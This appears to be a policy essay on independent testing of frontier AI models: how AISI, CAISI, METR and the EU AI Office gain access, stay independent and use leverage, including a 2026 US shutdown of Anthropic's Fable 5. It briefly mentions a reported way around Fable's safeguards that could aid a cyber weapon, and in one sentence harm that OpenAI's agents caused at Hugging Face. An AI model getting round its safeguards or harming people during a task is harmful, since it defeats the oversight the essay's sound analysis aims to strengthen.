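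When one AISI team helps the developer and another judges the model, it is hard to decide what they may tell each other. The developer will treat the helpers as inspectors and say less if they pass on everything they learn. But if they pass on nothing, the judges have to rediscover every fault. Suppose the helpers know of ten faults and the developer repairs seven before launch. The judges might find only one of the other three, and their report would make the model look much safer than AISI knew it to be.

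A sensible rule would require the helpers to give the judges a list of unrepaired faults at launch and keep everything else confidential. The developer could then discuss a fault freely and keep it off the list by fixing it. This wouldn't reassure a developer that expected to leave many faults unrepaired, but the public has the strongest interest in hearing about those faults.

AISI has enough technical staff to try this. CAISI would struggle because it has $10 million a year and five developers to cover. It could keep helping developers and leave the judging to an outside body, as long as the developer didn't choose that body.

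### Outside experts inside the company

METR's team at Anthropic works under a different arrangement, evaluating the company from the inside. The team can learn things that no test of a finished product would reveal, such as when most of Anthropic's staff began using a model that the company never released to the public. That date helped METR measure Anthropic's progress between launches.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI, one of which is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) doesn't specify that these experts should work inside companies, but placing them there would be one way to apply the principle. Burnham also offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation.

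This kind of assessment needn't take many people. METR's took about 27 weeks of one person's time, so similar studies of all five developers that work with CAISI would take between two and three years of staff time. Getting permission would be harder, because the White House asked American companies in September to withhold new models from AISI and might well object to British officials working at OpenAI's offices.

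Experts who work alongside a company's staff may come to adopt their assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at each nuclear plant and limits how many years they can stay at the same one. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, perhaps every six months, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

A developer could also, in principle, read evaluators' notes and drafts if they write on its computers. Evaluators should be able to examine evidence on the developer's systems but write their conclusions on their own machines. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's access has raised questions about independent oversight.

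### Standards for outside evaluators

Common standards would make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator that accepts weak terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, launched AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed a scale of assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

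Another proposal, from January 2026, matches access to risk. Evaluators would get the deepest access, including to a model's internal workings and comprehensive information about it, when the model is a large advance on its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the results. Developers would not have to provide this much access for a minor update.

Developers have begun to set their own standards for evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It and other companies have also pledged, in a White House accord, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But a pledge like this lets the company choose who qualifies. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which is also its commercial partner in bringing Claude to business customers. Accenture is large enough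 that it may not depend much on this income, but a standard written by someone else would probably require Accenture to publish the amount.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is valuable for evaluators to verify companies' claims, but worries that talk of verification is premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that these claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that the science is too young for outsiders to trust a verdict without the supporting evidence. For now, Cotra most wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

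Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Even by that standard, METR's November assessment fell well short, because readers could see the verdict but not most of the evidence that mattered. An agreement could address this by listing evidence that the evaluator may always publish, such as benchmark scores for released models. It could also require the developer to release other evidence after a year, when most of it would be less useful to competitors.

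### What if a developer breaks its promise?

When a developer signs an agreement, a damaging finding is only a possibility. In the original example, the chance of one is 0.3 and the loss is 20, so the developer's expected loss is 6 even if the tester publishes everything. Once the tester has found something damaging, the developer faces a loss of 20 and may now have reason to break a promise it made when the expected loss was small.

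Suppose a developer would lose 11 units by breaking its promise, counting the bad publicity and the loss of help with future models. It would break the promise to avoid a loss of 20 units, but it would do better to keep it if a quick repair cut that loss to 10. Giving developers time for repairs therefore makes them more likely both to sign an agreement and to honour it.

A voluntary tester may have no practical way to enforce a promise of access. If the agreement isn't a binding contract, the tester can't sue for breach of it, and even if it is, a court case would probably end long after the model's launch. The developer may be better able to enforce the tester's confidentiality duties, which can have legal force, so a badly drafted agreement could bind only the tester.

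The safest terms are those the tester can carry out alone. If the tester already holds the results and the agreement lets it publish them without further consent, the developer can't suppress the report by cancelling the next meeting. A promise to supply next year's model is much weaker, because the developer still has to keep it. If the developer breaks that promise, the tester's main remedy is to announce the breach, so the agreement should explicitly exempt such an announcement from confidentiality.

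## Can a government gain leverage before it has a testing law?

A voluntary tester can rarely enforce the terms of an access agreement, but its government may have other ways to put pressure on developers that refuse access. It can threaten to pass a law, use its power as a customer, apply laws written for other purposes, or embarrass a developer in public. The United States did several of these things in 2026. It got developers to promise more access, but the public learned less about the testing than before.

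### The threat of a law

A company may accept a voluntary agreement because it expects something worse if it refuses. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a polluter an agreement, and if they can't agree, the legislature may impose a limit on pollution. The company will accept any agreement that costs it no more than the law would, after allowing for the chance that the law never passes. The regulator will reject any agreement that it expects to be worse for the public than leaving the matter to the legislature. The terms they reach within this range depend on their bargaining power.

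Suppose a testing law would cost a developer 12 units. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a law if it refuses to cooperate and no chance if it agrees, it will accept an agreement that costs it up to 6 units. If it thinks the chance after refusing is only 10%, it will accept a cost of up to 1.2. An agreement may also let the developer choose the least expensive way to meet the agreement's goals, so the public can sometimes gain as much from an agreement as from a law that costs the developer more.

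The threat of a law is weaker when several developers face it together. If a law would mean a loss of 12 for one developer, and its refusal raises the chance of that law only from 20% to 30%, refusing adds just 1.2 to its expected loss. Each developer therefore has some reason to refuse and rely on its rivals to cooperate.

Britain's experience only partly fits the theory. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, and AISI's early access improved between spring 2024 and January 2025. But AISI's closest work with OpenAI came later in 2025, after ministers had delayed the bill, so the threat of a law probably wasn't the main reason for that work.

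### Sanctions that escalate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for combining cooperation with force in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company keeps refusing to comply. It should ease off once the company cooperates. Persuasion should then settle most disputes, because the company knows what comes later. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will find it harder to get companies to comply, because they will doubt that it will use that sanction.

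Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture. Repeated dealings build trust between inspectors and companies, but they also give the company more chances to win the inspector over. To counter this, they proposed bringing in public-interest groups that would see the same information as the regulator, join the negotiations, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator wouldn't.

AISI can persuade a developer or criticise it publicly, but it has no stronger sanction. The American government turned out to have a very strong sanction, but few options between that and persuasion or public criticism.

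### Contracts and publicity

A government could refuse to buy any model unless its tester had early access and could publish the results. This would pressure only developers that wanted the government's business, and the strength of that pressure would depend on how much the contracts were worth.

A government can also use its purchasing power for aims unrelated to testing. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a court in California found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. Other developers will have noticed the penalty for a contract dispute and may be more careful about refusing the government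 in future.

Publicity requires much less from a government. The Commons science committee wanted to use it in 2024, when it asked for the names of developers that had refused access. In October 2026 MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in public about how they worked with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee had just heard from former employees who left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns.

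But MPs can't easily embarrass a company for breaking an agreement that they haven't seen.

### The June order and the shutdown of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

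The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. By then, the government's treatment of Anthropic had made declining look risky.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to everybody else. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

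The two sides give very different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from its former AI adviser David Sacks. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them first.

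Anthropic held that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested the one case in which Fable had produced code to exploit a flaw and found that every other model it tried could do the same.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law. The department can use that law to "inform" a single company privately that it needs a licence, and has often done so to restrict sales of chips to China. This is quick because the department doesn't have to consult anyone or write a general rule.

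It is less clear that the law applies to a chatbot. Rozenshtein thinks the law fits a model's weights best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad asks the model a question. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also expresses doubt that access to a model counts as a controlled export. Anthropic complied while disputing the decision, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, so no court settled the question.

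The pressure won commitments from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. It retrained a filter to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

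Some of this might have happened anyway. Anthropic had been working with American officials on testing for nearly two years, and says its promises mix existing work with new proposals.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

The government's next intervention came before a launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time an American AI company had received such a request before releasing a model. OpenAI complied the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.

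OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

OpenAI may have cooperated largely because of what had just happened to its rival Anthropic. Adam Conner argues this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and calls the government's programme "voluntary" in name only. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Both could be true, since Anthropic's experience would have made a company that was already cooperating even less willing to refuse.

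The White House denied that it was licensing models, and in July an official told CNBC that it did not approve companies' releases. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reported the official's statement, also described the government choosing who got early access.

In early August the White House finished the framework but decided not to publish it. The framework isn't classified, but an official said this didn't oblige the government to "broadcast" it. It covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term it doesn't clearly define, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, The Next Web reports.

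Secrecy causes practical problems for the programme. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings won't join because they don't know enough about it. Even companies that were briefed are essentially relying on memory, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. The same article says the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm their models cause before release, such as the harm OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face.

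In October, Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI needs to know this before it can plan its testing. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information.

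### Did leverage make American testers more independent?

The government now depends less on developers' goodwill. In the original example of the participation condition, the developer would lose 1 by refusing, so it accepted candour of up to 0.5. Suppose it also fears a 10% chance that refusing will lead to a shutdown, with a loss of 30. Its expected loss from refusing rises from 1 to 4, and it will accept a tester that publishes everything.

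But the participation condition sets only an upper limit on candour, and a government can choose to be less candid than developers would accept. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the reported ban on CAISI publishing its findings as a pause while officials put the June order into effect. The government had gained enough leverage to insist on publication, but it used its authority over its own tester to prevent it.

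CAISI's findings don't seem to have decided the Fable case either. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government relied on a report from one of Anthropic's investors to shut down a model over a weakness in safeguards that its own testers rated highly. CAISI may have reached its view only after the shutdown. It has published nothing about the case, so the public has only Anthropic's account.

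Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government treated companies equally. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the occasion to celebrate having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It made a request to OpenAI and issued an order to Anthropic, perhaps because only Anthropic had refused to cooperate, or perhaps because it disliked Anthropic. Outsiders would need to see the standard that officials applied and their reasons to judge between these explanations.

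The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that people can suspect a company got approval through political connections, or that evaluators ignored a serious fault. These worries aren't confined to one side of politics. Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the process could rule it out.

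The American system also lacks the middle steps that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies for a security problem. For example, the government might have given Anthropic two weeks to block the technique, then fined the company for each day it was late. By the government's own account, it went from making a request to shutting down the models within hours.

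Arbitrary use of government power may make companies more supportive of a law. Anthropic responded to the shutdown by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days earlier, so the company was already inclined to support such a process. But any developer that has seen a government shut down a rival's product has more reason to want rules that limit the government as well as developers.

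### Britain's promised law

British ministers have promised to give testing a legal basis but have not done so. The campaign group ControlAI points out that Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, said Labour would work to make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. In its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government also promised to make AISI a statutory body. The following month, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the AI bill to align with the Trump administration.

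The AI minister still mentions the possibility of legislation. Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December, though, Reynolds warned that a law could cause Britain to lose access to models. Developers that heard this will presumably think a law less likely, and by Segerson and Miceli's reasoning they should now concede less to avoid one.

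Making AISI a statutory body wouldn't necessarily give it any leverage over developers. Parliament could protect AISI's budget, its director and its right to publish without requiring any company to hand over a model. That would make AISI more independent of ministers, which the American experience suggests is valuable, but developers would face the same consequences for refusing AISI as they do now.

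The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further in its November 2026 report, which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends action on all of them. Three of the gaps directly affect a tester:

| Gap | What happens now | What a legal power could add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AISI asks, and the developer may refuse | A penalty for refusing |
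| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI sees the internal records that a developer chooses to share | A right to check the claims against the underlying evidence |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI can advise a developer to wait | An order to wait |

Access to models and the power to halt a release work best together. With access alone, AISI could find a serious danger and still have to rely on the developer to act. If ministers could halt a release but AISI had no access, they would have to act on whatever evidence reached them, as the American government did with Amazon's report.

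The committee also wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to define which harms and risks are acceptable, rather than leaving this to developers. Without that definition, a British regulator could face the same complaint as the US Commerce Department, that companies don't know in advance what would lead to a ban.

The list also includes weak controls on models that developers use only internally, the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and poor protection for whistleblowers. These gaps concern dangers that testing before release would miss. The committee suggests that Britain may also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to a danger that no tester had thought to look for, but a court might rule only after the harm had happened.

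The committee says that the voluntary cooperation behind AISI's work "must be protected and strengthened", and it doesn't see legal powers as a replacement for that cooperation.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards. This would keep scarce experts in one place and allow the people who find a danger to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute prefers a dedicated regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute feared that AISI would lose developers' trust if it enforced rules.

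A government could also divide the work between two bodies without the strict secrecy that oliritchie proposed. A regulator would order the developer to hand over a model, AISI would test it and report, and the regulator would decide what to do. AISI would no longer need the developer's permission for basic access, so the developer would have less to threaten it with. The developer could still withhold extra help, such as a special version of a safeguard.

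The United States shows that separating the roles isn't enough. The NSA decides which models the framework covers, CAISI tests models, and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access. No published rule requires the department to follow CAISI's findings, or even to respond to them. A British law could require the regulator to publish AISI's main conclusions, with dangerous details removed, and to give reasons whenever it decided differently. Ministers would then find it much harder to ignore an inconvenient result, whether or not it favoured the company.

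### The EU AI Office and foreign companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include refusing access for an evaluation.

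This is much closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The AI Office can discuss a problem with a developer before it asks for changes, and it has several options short of banning a model.

But the Act doesn't require a developer to get the AI Office's approval before a release, so the Office might not evaluate a dangerous model until people are already using it. The Office also has limited influence over models that a company keeps for its own use. Politics could interfere too, because the Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States. These powers are only four months old, so it isn't yet clear how developers will respond to a serious dispute.

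Britain could copy the EU's approach, but its smaller market would give it less leverage. The riskier developer from the earlier examples has a 0.6 chance of a damaging finding. Suppose British sales are worth 3 units to it and EU sales another 6. If Britain alone made testing a condition of sale, the developer would accept candour of up to 0.42. If Britain and the EU acted together, it would accept up to 0.92.

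The developer's own government can undo most of this. If the United States imposed a penalty of 10 on the developer for sharing the model, the limit would fall to 0.08 even with Britain and the EU acting together. If Britain acted alone, the developer would refuse even a tester that published nothing. The hold on AISI's access in September showed that this can happen in practice. In July the Commons science committee had already concluded from the American restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

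Britain has some influence beyond its market. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could reach staff and offices there, although its parent company is American. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt and difficult to control once released. Britain could do little more than stop companies from selling services based on them.

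The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. A convention would help AISI only if it limited when one government can tell its companies to withhold models from another government's testers. The White House included "trusted partners" in its June order but has not said publicly whether a foreign government can be one, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
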